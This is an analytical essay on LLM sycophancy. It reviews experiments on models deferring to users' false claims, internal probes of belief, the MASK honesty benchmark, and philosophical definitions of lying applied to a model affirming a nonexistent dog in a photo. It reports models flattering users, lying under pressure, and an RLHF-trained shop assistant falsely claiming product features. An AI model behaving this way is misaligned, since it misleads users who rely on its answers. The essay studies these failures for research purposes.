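Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, had ten frontier models judge 240 moral vignettes and compared each reply with the reply to the same prompt without the user's opinion. A fairly confident opposing opinion had an effect about 40 percentage points larger on vignettes where the model's repeated answers had been split than on those where all 21 had agreed. Claude Sonnet 5 still moved by 17.5 points on the unanimous vignettes. Some of these unanimous judgments may have been less certain than they looked, since a model with a 13%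 chance of giving the other verdict could still produce 21 matching answers.

### Who makes the claim and who sees the answer

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) make the most direct argument for updating. They gave four frontier models multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, and kept the ones each model answered correctly. They then added a sentence endorsing a plausible wrong option and varied who endorsed it.

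The models followed credible sources, such as experts, textbooks and lookup tools, more often than they followed the user. They followed a source more often as its stated accuracy rose from 20% to 50% and 90%. When the user and a professor endorsed different wrong options, the models that changed their answer usually chose the professor's option. These results are consistent with the models treating a claim as evidence and updating their estimate.

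Shapira and colleagues also varied the audience. They told the model either that the user would see its answer or that only a private grader would, and that its score depended only on being correct. The user's false claim shifted answers by similar amounts in both conditions. In a separate points game, they checked that the models could use the information about who would see the answer.

This is good evidence that the agreement doesn't depend on the user seeing the answer. The agreement could still be a habit, since training that rewarded agreement could make a model repeat the user's answer whoever reads it. The experiment also measured only answers, so it can't show that any estimate moved.

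The user seems to have some extra influence. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) asked models for probabilities in tasks such as predicting how a conversation would end, then added an opinion from either a named third party or the user. For GPT-4o-mini, the third party's opinion multiplied the odds of the endorsed outcome by about 1.38, and attributing it to the user raised them by only another 8%. For Llama-3.2-3B, the third party's opinion had no positive effect, but attributing it to the user multiplied the odds by about 1.87. Ignoring third parties while trusting the user so much is hard to defend as an update, though a model could reasonably give first-hand testimony more weight than second-hand. *BASIL* doesn't treat these stated probabilities as internal states.

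### Wishes and oversized updates

A stated wish is an even better test than a change of speaker, because "I'd be pleased if you said B" gives no evidence for B. Shapira and colleagues tested two open-weight models with such messages, though for another purpose. The table shows the percentage of times each model yielded, with and without a system prompt warning against sycophancy.

| User's message | Llama-3.1-8B | With warning | Qwen2.5-7B | With warning |
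|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief ("I believe the answer is B") | 57.4 | 21.8 | 51.3 | 48.3 |
| Wish ("I really want the answer to be B") | 57.7 | 4.3 | 73.6 | 41.8 |

Llama yielded to wishes about as often as to beliefs, and Qwen yielded to wishes more often. Updating on evidence can't explain this pattern. The models may have taken the wish as an instruction to output B, which would change the answer without changing any estimate. In both models, the warning also removed a much larger share of the yielding to wishes than of the yielding to beliefs. So at least part of the response to a stated belief may work differently from compliance with a wish.

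In the same experiments, when the user asserted a wrong answer, Llama's log-odds for it rose by 5.59 on average, which multiplies the odds by about 270. On a question with four options, an update of that size would be appropriate if the user were right about 99% of the time and their wrong choices were spread evenly. Qwen's shift of 16.37 multiplies the odds by about 13 million. If these shifts are updates, they are far too large for a sentence that begins "I believe". But they are shifts in the probability of writing a letter, which needn't match the model's estimate of how likely that answer is to be correct given the evidence.

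Shapira and colleagues then identified 1,000 weights in each model that supported deference to the user and set them to zero. They chose the weights using only examples of deference. The table gives the average log-odds shift towards the answer the user asserted.

| Claim | Llama, before | Llama, after | Qwen, before | Qwen, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User asserts a wrong answer | 5.59 | 3.63 | 16.37 | 9.42 |
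| Reliable source corrects a wrong answer | 6.14 | 2.86 | 24.86 | 18.72 |

In Llama, the intervention reduced useful corrections by 53% and harmful deference by 35%. In Qwen, it reduced corrections by 25% and deference by 42%. Removing random weights of similar size had almost no effect on how often the models yielded to users. When Shapira and colleagues repeated the search using only reliable sources, about a third of the weights matched those found originally, compared with 70–85% when they repeated the original search on new examples. The two behaviours therefore depend on some, but not all, of the same weights.

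That mechanism might revise the model's estimate, or it might copy an answer from the prompt. Copying would work the same way whether the user's claim was true or false. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, found that models rarely corrected wrong answers to short factual questions when the user only asked again or agreed with them, but often did when the user supplied the right answer. When Qwen2.5 and Llama-3-8B switched to the right answer on two of the datasets, they usually repeated the user's exact wording.

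### What the internal measurements add

*When Truth Is Overridden* looks for the original preference inside the model. It tested seven models of about seven billion parameters on four-option questions from MMLU, which is easier than MMLU-Pro. The user stated a belief in a randomly chosen wrong option, and the models chose that option 63.7% of the time on average, though this includes questions they would have got wrong anyway.

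For Llama-3.1-8B, the study applied a layer readout to the four options and rescaled their scores:

$$\mathrm{DS}(x) = \frac{l_x - l_{\min}}{l_{\max} - l_{\min}}$$

Here $l_x$ is the score of option $x$, and $l_{\min}$ and $l_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest of the four scores. If the scores are 2, 5, 3 and 1, the options get 0.25, 1, 0.5 and 0. When the user gave no opinion, the correct answer's score rose above the others in layers 16 to 19. When the user gave one, the model never strongly preferred the correct answer, and the user's option became the highest-scoring at about layer 19.

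This differs from late-layer override, in which the correct answer leads until the later layers. It fits a changed estimate better than a changed answer alone, because the readout shows no remaining preference for the original answer. But the readout measures which answer the model is about to give. If the model starts producing the user's answer early on, the curves could look the same even if its original estimate remains in a form the readout doesn't detect.

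The study's patching experiment can't show whether the claim changes the model's estimate or only its answer. In Llama, copying states from runs without an opinion into runs with one lowered agreement by 36%, and copying in the other direction raised it to 47%. But the states were copied at the last layer, which already determines the answer, so the patching would have a similar effect whatever caused the deference.

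A better objection to updating is that claimed expertise made almost no difference. Calling the user a beginner or a professor changed agreement by at most 4.4 percentage points in any model. Yet Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, which both studies tested, shifted more toward claims from Shapira and colleagues' reliable sources than toward claims from the user, so these models can evidently respond to some descriptions of reliability. They may discount a user's claim to be a professor because anyone can make it, but then they should also discount a bare "I believe".

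*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) compared yielding on facts, where the model dropped a factual correction after pushback, with yielding on opinions, where it dropped a neutral stance and endorsed the user's opinion. The two might look different inside the model if yielding on facts involves revising its estimate of a fact. The table gives AUCs for how well probes separated replies that yielded from replies that didn't.

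| Probe trained on → tested on | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Facts → facts | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Facts → opinions | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Opinions → opinions | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Opinions → facts | 0.87 | 0.70 |

The two kinds look similar in Gemma and more distinct in Llama. The cosine similarity between their steering directions (1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones) is 0.84 in Gemma and −0.11 in Llama. But Baez and colleagues took the hidden states from the end of the finished reply, so their probes may have learned to detect the language of agreement. Even the similarity in Gemma therefore doesn't show that the model's factual estimates stayed the same.

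Tran's results are harder to explain if the user's claim changes the model's estimate. Qwen2.5-7B sometimes abandoned a correct answer after a user argued for a wrong one. On these questions, the probability that the model assigned to its current answer being true fell by 0.85 on average. That probability can't have started above 1, so the model gave its newly adopted answers an average probability of at most 0.15. We would expect this if the model was merely agreeing with the user, provided that the user's message was still in its context when it made the rating.

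Stated confidence is less useful here because it can fall even when accuracy doesn't. Tran found that this happened with Qwen when the user kept talking. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026), models that eventually changed their answer started at a confidence of about 4.2 out of 5 and reported less with each round of persuasion, but this decline may not reflect a gradual change in their estimates.

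Truth probes can mislead too. Tran trained one on Qwen's first answers, and the probe's score later rose for wrong answers whether the model kept or corrected them. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) found that in role-play conversations, a direction that separated true from false answers reversed for questions about the conversation's subject but stayed roughly stable for general questions. Such a reversal could mean that the model's estimates changed, or that the direction no longer meant the same thing.

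### From remembered facts to a visible bench

These studies tested facts in a model's memory, which a user may well know better than the model does. With the bench, the evidence is in the prompt, and a claim made after the photo leaves the image tokens unchanged whether it changes the model's estimate or only its answer. Researchers therefore need to look for a changed estimate at the answer position.

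The results on images so far fit a simple Bayesian update poorly. In *Talked Out of the Truth*, bare statements swayed models more than claims expressed with firm conviction, and LLaVA-1.5 accepted the user's claim on MM-SY almost regardless of the photo.

An experiment that separates the hypotheses would vary the strength of both kinds of evidence.

1. Take photos of benches with and without a dog, at several levels of blur, and place each before the user's message.
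2. Train a probe at the answer position to estimate whether an object is present, using other objects and neutral questions. Check that when it reads 90%, it is right about 90% of the time, and that steering along its direction changes the model's neutral answers.
3. Add one of four messages: an assertion that there is a dog, the same assertion from a source with a stated accuracy, a wish for a dog, or a remark about a dog at home.
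4. Record the probe's estimate and the answer. Then ask whether the seat is free, and tell the model that only a grader will see the reply.

For some photos, the probe puts the chance that the bench is empty at 90%. If a user says there is a dog on the bench, and users are five times more likely to say so when there is one, Bayes' rule lowers that chance to about 64%. A model whose estimate falls to about that level, and falls further when the source is more reliable, is updating roughly as it should. A fall to 5% would still be an update, but an excessive one. If the estimate stays near 90% while the model names a breed, and the model then tells the grader that the seat is free, the claim has changed only its answer.

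A third possibility is that the word "dog" disturbs the model's reading of the photo, whether or not anyone has claimed that a dog is there. This is the case if the wish and the remark about a dog at home lower the estimate as much as the assertion does.

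## Whether affirming a false claim about an image is dishonest

Suppose the user shows a model the image of the empty bench and writes, "There's a dog on the bench, isn't there?", and the model replies, "Yes, there is." The reply is false, but whether it is dishonest depends on what the model believed when it replied and, on some definitions, on what it was trying to achieve. Philosophers wrote those definitions for people, so applying them to a model requires deciding which of its internal states, if any, count as beliefs.

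### Lying and deceiving

*The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) gives the traditional definition of lying as telling another person something you believe is false, intending them to believe it. A lie can therefore turn out to be true. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner lies to his captors by saying that a comrade is hiding in a cemetery, which he believes is untrue, but the comrade turns out to be there. By the same definition, a model that reports a dog because it misread the photo is wrong but not lying.

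Many philosophers deny that lying requires an intention to deceive. A witness who is afraid of the defendant may give false testimony without hoping that anyone will believe it, and it seems natural to call that a lie. Roy Sorensen defines lying as asserting what you don't believe. Thomas Carson instead requires that the speaker guarantee, at least implicitly, that the statement is true.

Carson also weakens the belief condition, so that a speaker can lie by saying something they think is probably false, or merely don't believe. If the user's claim lowers a model's confidence that the bench is empty from 90% to 64%, the model still rates "yes" as probably false, and an unqualified "yes" could be a lie on Carson's account. A defender of the traditional definition could reply that 64% confidence doesn't amount to a belief. A model that never settled the question, as Eldagla and colleagues propose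 for X-rays, could be lying only if not believing the statement is enough.

The user's wording can also affect whether a false answer counts as a lie. The encyclopedia discusses a beggar with no children who says that all his children need medical attention. If he thinks this sentence is neither true nor false, he hasn't said anything he believes is false, so he isn't lying on the traditional definition, even if he means to deceive. By the same reasoning, a model that fully believed the bench was empty might not be lying if it answered "What breed is the dog?" with "a golden retriever". Not everyone accepts this argument, but it is a reason to judge the plain "yes" instead.

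Going along with a wrong description can also be cooperative. In an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, two party guests discuss "the man drinking a martini" although both know that his drink isn't a martini. Cooperation could likewise excuse a model that accepts "bus" for the only train in a photo. It is a weaker excuse in the bench example, because there is no other animal the user could mean.

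Deceiving, unlike lying, requires success but doesn't require a false statement. On the traditional definition, the deceiver intentionally causes someone to have a false belief. Our user already believes the dog is there, so the model's "yes" counts as deception only under a broader definition that includes causing someone to *keep* a false belief. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan also drop the requirement of intention. On their account, nearly every deferring reply deceives a sincere user, even if the model can't make out the bench. In most experiments, though, nobody is deceived, because the researcher who wrote the claim knows it is false.

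A true statement can also deceive. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some language models reliably deceive with misleading statements that aren't false. "Golden retrievers often look tired after a walk" would sustain our user's mistaken belief that the image shows a dog without asserting that there is one. A test that checks only for a false "yes" would miss this kind of deception.

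### Indifference to the truth

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used the word "bullshit" for speech produced with indifference to whether it is true. A liar has to keep track of the truth in order to contradict it, whereas an indifferent speaker doesn't need to. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, turn this into a score for language models. Let $p$ be the probability that a model gives to a statement being true, and let $y$ be 1 if the model asserts the statement and 0 if it denies it. The Bullshit Index is

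$$\mathrm{BI} = 1 - |r|, \qquad r = \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_0}{\sigma_p}\sqrt{q(1-q)}$$

Here $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the average $p$ for asserted and denied statements, $\sigma_p$ is the standard deviation of $p$, and $q$ is the share of statements asserted. An index near 0 means the model's claims closely follow its estimates, and an index near 1 means the two are almost unrelated.

In a hypothetical set of 100 bench photos, half include a dog. The model's $p$ for "there is a dog" is 0.9 for the photos with a dog and 0.1 for the rest. The user claims there is a dog in every photo, and the model agrees for all 50 photos with a dog and 40 of the 50 without. Then $\mu_1 = 0.544$, $\mu_0 = 0.1$, $\sigma_p = 0.4$ and $q = 0.9$, so $r = 0.33$ and the index is 0.67. If the model had wrongly agreed for only two of the photos without a dog, the index would be 0.04.

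Liang and colleagues interpret a correlation near −1 as lying. But a model that lies only to agree with users would rarely produce one, because its replies are true whenever the user is right. It would score as indifferent on the index. If the model says "yes" to every photo, as LLaVA-1.5 did in the J-lens test, the index is undefined, although this is about the clearest possible case of indifference. An experimenter could avoid the undefined result by having the user sometimes deny a dog that is there. A model that always copied the user would then score close to 1.

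Their results do show how training can produce something like indifference. In a simulated shop, an assistant sees a table of product features, and a customer who can see only the prices asks for a particular feature. The table below shows how often Llama-3-8B told the customer that the cheapest product had the feature, before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The training here rewarded the model for satisfying the customer.

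| What the assistant's table lists | Claims the feature, before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Liang and colleagues conclude that the model becomes uncommitted to reporting the truth rather than confused about it. But it isn't wholly indifferent to the truth, since it still claims the feature more often when the product has it. The customer wants the feature but doesn't assert that the product has it, so this case is closer to a user wishing there were a dog in the image than to a user claiming there is one.

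### The MASK standard

*Machine Bullshit* estimates a model's belief from its answers to multiple-choice questions. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) also estimates belief from answers, and uses them to label individual replies as lies.

1. Give the model a prompt that puts it under pressure to state something false, such as a request for a misleading press statement.
2. Ask about the same fact neutrally three times. For a yes/no fact, add two related questions.
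3. If the neutral answers are consistent, treat them as the model's belief. If they aren't, record that it has no belief.
4. Count the reply under pressure as a lie if it contradicts the belief.

Ren and colleagues measure honesty separately from accuracy, since a model can be honest about a mistaken belief. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). Among the ten leading early-2025 models whose scores the paper lists, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least often (26.6% of cases) and Grok 2 most often (63.0%). When the researchers later asked GPT-4o whether its replies had been true, its answers matched their labels 83.6% of the time.

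Applying the same procedure to the bench would not be enough to show that the model lied, even if it said "no" to every neutral question and "yes" after the user's claim. MASK's definition of lying includes an intention to make someone believe the statement, and the benchmark doesn't check for this intention in each reply. Ren and colleagues built it into their scenarios, most of which give the model some reason to mislead. A user who mentions a dog gives no such reason. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses a stricter label, under which a wrong answer to something the model otherwise gets right is a lie only if the model was instructed to deceive, so no reply to our user would qualify.

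Ren and colleagues also excluded prompts that might change the model's belief, such as "new evidence suggests X". A user's statement that there is a dog is evidence too, so the same rule arguably excludes the bench message.

Photos add a further difficulty because the model has to interpret them anew in each run, whereas a fact it has learned, such as the capital of France, is in its weights whether or not anyone is pressing it to lie. A correct answer to a neutral question about a photo therefore doesn't guarantee that the model interpreted the photo the same way after the false claim. In MASK's closest scenario, the model's instructions contain private facts. According to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), these cases need no separate belief test because the facts are already in the prompt. Photo cases would still need one, because the model can misread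 the photo.

A model may answer neutral questions consistently without reading the image. If it says "no" to neutral questions and "yes" to claims by default, as Qwen2-VL seemed to do with X-rays, it would meet MASK's criteria for lying even if it couldn't read the image. Repeating the neutral questions with photos that do contain a dog would reveal this default, because the model would still answer "no".

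### When an internal state counts as a belief

Hidden states might show what the model believed if its outputs can't. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained a classifier on a language model's hidden states and reported that it could distinguish true statements from false ones. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, used no labels. They paired each question with both "yes" and "no" and searched the hidden states for a direction that consistently marked one answer as true and the other as false.

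*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) found that both methods fail to generalise in basic ways. Azaria and Mitchell's statements had included "Penguins can fly" but no negations such as "Penguins cannot fly". On a set of common facts, adding negations cut the accuracy of Azaria and Mitchell's kind of probe from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even after some training on other negated sentences. The probe had learned something other than truth that matched it in the original data.

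They reject the argument that a system trained only to predict words can't have beliefs, and they don't conclude that language models lack them. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, not for truth, yet people still track the truth in many areas because it is useful. A model might track the truth for the same reason.

Herrmann and Levinstein's later paper, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), proposes four conditions for counting a state as a belief. A state can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree. The table applies them to a probe that outputs "no dog".

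| Condition | What it requires | Test on the bench photos |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The reading is usually right where the model should know the answer | "No dog" for clear photos of empty benches, and not for occupied ones |
| Coherence | The readings fit together logically and survive rewording | "There is a dog" scores low whenever "there is no dog" scores high |
| Uniformity | The same method of reading works across subjects | The probe also works for a missing hat, a wrong colour and a wrong count |
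| Use | The model relies on the state in the way it would rely on a belief | Changing the state changes other answers, such as whether the seat is free |

Accuracy is the easiest criterion to meet, and the one most likely to be met by accident. For example, the absence probe on Qwen3-VL-30B may have been accurate because it detected edited photos rather than missing objects.

**Coherence** rules out some states that could be mistaken for the model's belief, but not a state that tracks what the *user* thinks. That state would also be coherent, because the user accepts "there is a dog" and rejects "there is no dog". Herrmann and Levinstein make a similar point about Burns and colleagues' method, which could just as well find what most Westerners believe. So a search for coherent directions, run on prompts that contain a false claim, might find a direction that tracks the claim instead of the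 photo. Many absence probes can't be tested for coherence at all, because they score a single noun rather than a sentence.

The image results look weakest on **uniformity**. Zhou's near/far probe for Qwen failed on unedited photos, and Ma, Yan and Wu's verifiers missed most descriptions with an altered attribute. Herrmann and Levinstein treat uniformity as partly practical because it depends on the methods available, so a better way of reading hidden states could improve the results.

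**Use** is the condition that matters most for dishonesty, and the disputed answer alone can't test it. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a model trying to deceive would also do better with true beliefs, so a wrong answer doesn't show that the model ignored its "no dog" state. A second answer that depends on the same fact would help. The units that Kim and colleagues found in LLaVA-1.5 slightly influence yes/no answers, but the experiment didn't test whether they affect anything else.

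Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes. He tested four detectors on 13 language models trained to hold hidden beliefs, and verified those beliefs from the models' written reasoning. The detectors that used hidden states or word probabilities did much worse on these models than on models told to lie. A judge reading the written reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because Cooney had chosen beliefs that showed up in that reasoning.

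von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, had language models play characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the eight probes they tried failed, particularly when the researchers compared correct and incorrect answers given under the same character prompt. A model that goes along with a user's dog may be doing something similar to playing a part. A fair test on the bench would therefore compare true and false "yes" replies to the same claim, not replies with and without one.

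### The case for calling it dishonest

One argument for calling the answer dishonest is that a user's false claim doesn't change the evidence in the image. A model that answers "no" when asked neutrally has shown that it can read that evidence. If it then says "yes" to a user who makes the false claim and relies on its answer, it misleads the user about something it was able to get right. We would call a person who did this dishonest without needing evidence from their brain.

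Sorensen and Carson don't require an intention to deceive, so the lack of a proven one is less of an obstacle to calling a model dishonest. Those who do require one could accept a functional substitute. Liang and colleagues suggest judging a model's "effective intent" by the outcomes it prioritises. If training rewarded agreement because people liked it, a model may agree for roughly the reason a flatterer does, even if it never plans anything.

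There is some sign, at least in text, that models don't accept what they say under pressure from a user. In Tran's experiments, Qwen2.5-7B tended to rate answers it had adopted this way as probably false, and giving such answers is close to asserting what one believes to be false.

The fact that a model's reply came from ordinary computation doesn't show that the reply was honest, since human lies also come from ordinary brain activity. In both cases, a mechanistic description alone doesn't settle whether the activity amounts to dishonesty.

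### The case against

Someone defending the model can accept all the probe results and still deny that they reveal a belief. A probe for "no dog" might detect a state that the rest of the network hardly uses, and the model gave the correct neutral answer in a different run, in which no one had mentioned a dog. Neither fact shows that the model had concluded "no dog" when it answered "yes". The same objection applies to Hong and Quan's "split beliefs", since a black image can alter a model's word probabilities without the model having reached any conclusion about the image.

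Late-layer override, where a middle layer favours "no" but the model answers "yes", doesn't establish dishonesty either. The "no" may be an intermediate result, like a subtotal on a long bill, which can differ from the final sum without making that sum a lie. The comparison would fail if the "no" persisted to the final layer and still guided other answers, such as whether the seat was free, because the model would then be using information that contradicts its answer. No one has yet shown this for a false claim about an image.

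The evidence on intention also leans towards the view that affirming a false claim isn't dishonest. In Shapira and colleagues' text experiments, models agreed with a user's wrong answer about as often when only a private grader would see the reply as when the user would see it. Someone trying to make the user believe something would have no reason to agree in a reply the user won't see. This result doesn't rule out a trained habit of agreeing, though such a habit wouldn't amount to an intention to deceive.

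Tran's result is harder to reconcile with the defence. One possible reply is that a rating given later, in response to a new question, may be a fresh judgment and not a report of what the model believed earlier. The result also concerns facts in the model's memory rather than images. Repeating the test with photos, while the false claim is still in the prompt, would be more useful than further argument about definitions.

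### Between lying and honest error

Someone can go against their better evidence in two ways. Suppose a man can see that a bench is empty, but his friend is sure there's a dog on it. He might agree while still believing the bench is empty. This is a lie on Sorensen's definition, even if he says it out of weakness and doesn't hope to mislead anyone. Or he might let his friend's confidence persuade him, although his own view of the bench is much better evidence. Telling him to be honest wouldn't help then, because he already believes what he says and his fault is poor judgment.

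A model's failures divide the same way. If the user's claim outweighs the model's reading of the image, the model resembles the first man only if that reading is a belief that persists while it answers. If the model revises its reading, it resembles the second man. The revision isn't even poor judgment if it is about as large as the user's reliability warrants.

If a model is indifferent to the truth, its reply would be the same whatever the photo showed. LLaVA-1.5 comes close to this on MM-SY, where it accepted nearly everything the user said, true or false. Indifference takes less evidence to show than lying, because it doesn't require the model to believe that the bench is empty. Failing to perceive the image correctly is not enough to show indifference, but if the model also accepts false claims about things it identifies easily, indifference is a better explanation than a failure of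 perception.

The next table shows whether "Yes, there is" is dishonest under each definition. In every case, the user believes the image contains a dog. The model answers the neutral question correctly in every case except the first.

| Definition | Lost in encoding | Never delivered | Outweighed | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lie: believed false, with intent to deceive | No | No | Only if the reading is a belief and the model intends to deceive | No |
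| Lie: believed false, no intent needed | No | No | If the reading is a belief | No |
| Lie: not believed true | If it has no view and doesn't trust the user | Same | If the reading is a belief, or nothing is settled | No |
| Intentional deception | No | No | Only with belief, intent and a user who stays misled | No |
| Deception, intended or not | Yes, if the user stays misled | Same | Same | Same |
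| Indifference to truth | If it would agree whatever it saw | Same | If the claim wins however clear the photo is | No, if the answer follows the new estimate |
| MASK's behavioural test | No, unless "no" is its default answer | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the claim counts as new evidence |
| Wrong answer under instruction to deceive | No | No | No | No |

The verdicts in the "never delivered" column depend on the assumption that evidence at the image tokens doesn't count as a belief until the model can use it to answer. Someone who rejects that assumption could reach verdicts closer to those in the "outweighed" column.

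MASK's test classifies three mechanisms in much the same way, although the traditional definition of lying separates them. It is therefore a good measure of inconsistency under pressure but a poor way to find out whether a model lied about a photo. Under the traditional definition, the reply could be a lie only if the model had a reading of the image that the user's claim outweighed. The model would also need a belief and an intention that nobody has demonstrated in such a case, so the charge of lying is unproven. Indifference is easier to support for models like LLaVA-1.5, and unintentional deception is easy to establish but carries little blame.

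### What the verdict changes

A user who acts on a wrong reading of an X-ray suffers the same immediate harm whether or not the model was dishonest. The user needs to know how strongly a "yes" supports the claim, which depends on how much more often the model says it when the claim is true than when it is false. In Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment, Llama-3-8B was 7.4 times as likely to claim a feature when the product had it as when it didn't. After RLHF, the ratio was 1.4. For LLaVA-1.5's agreement with users on MM-SY, the ratio is about 1.04, so its agreement is almost no evidence that the claim is true.

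Whether the model is being dishonest affects what to expect from it next. If it affirms a claim it believes is false, its explanations may be unreliable too, but a question that removes the reason to agree might get a correct answer. If it can't see the object, asking again won't help.

Whether the model is being dishonest matters most for choosing a remedy. If it is withholding a belief, training it to be honest makes sense. Anthropic reports on its Alignment Science Blog that training a model to answer honestly when prompts encouraged deception raised its average honesty rate from 27% to 52%, and that adding suitable prompts raised it to 65%. But our user doesn't encourage deception, and if the model has no belief about the bench, there is none for honesty training to bring out. Rewarding the model for saying "no" to false claims could teach it to disagree whether or not a claim is true,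 as happened with retrained versions of LLaVA-1.5, which also rejected most true corrections.

If the image tokens lack the evidence, the model needs a sharper image or a better vision encoder. If the tokens contain the evidence but the answer doesn't reflect it, a prompt that makes the model look for the object may be enough. Such a prompt helped Qwen3-VL-30B with removed objects, without appealing to honesty. If the claim shifts the model's estimate too far, training should teach it how much weight to give a user's word against a clear photo, using both true and false claims. If the model has become indifferent to the truth because its training rewarded satisfied users, developers should change what they reward.
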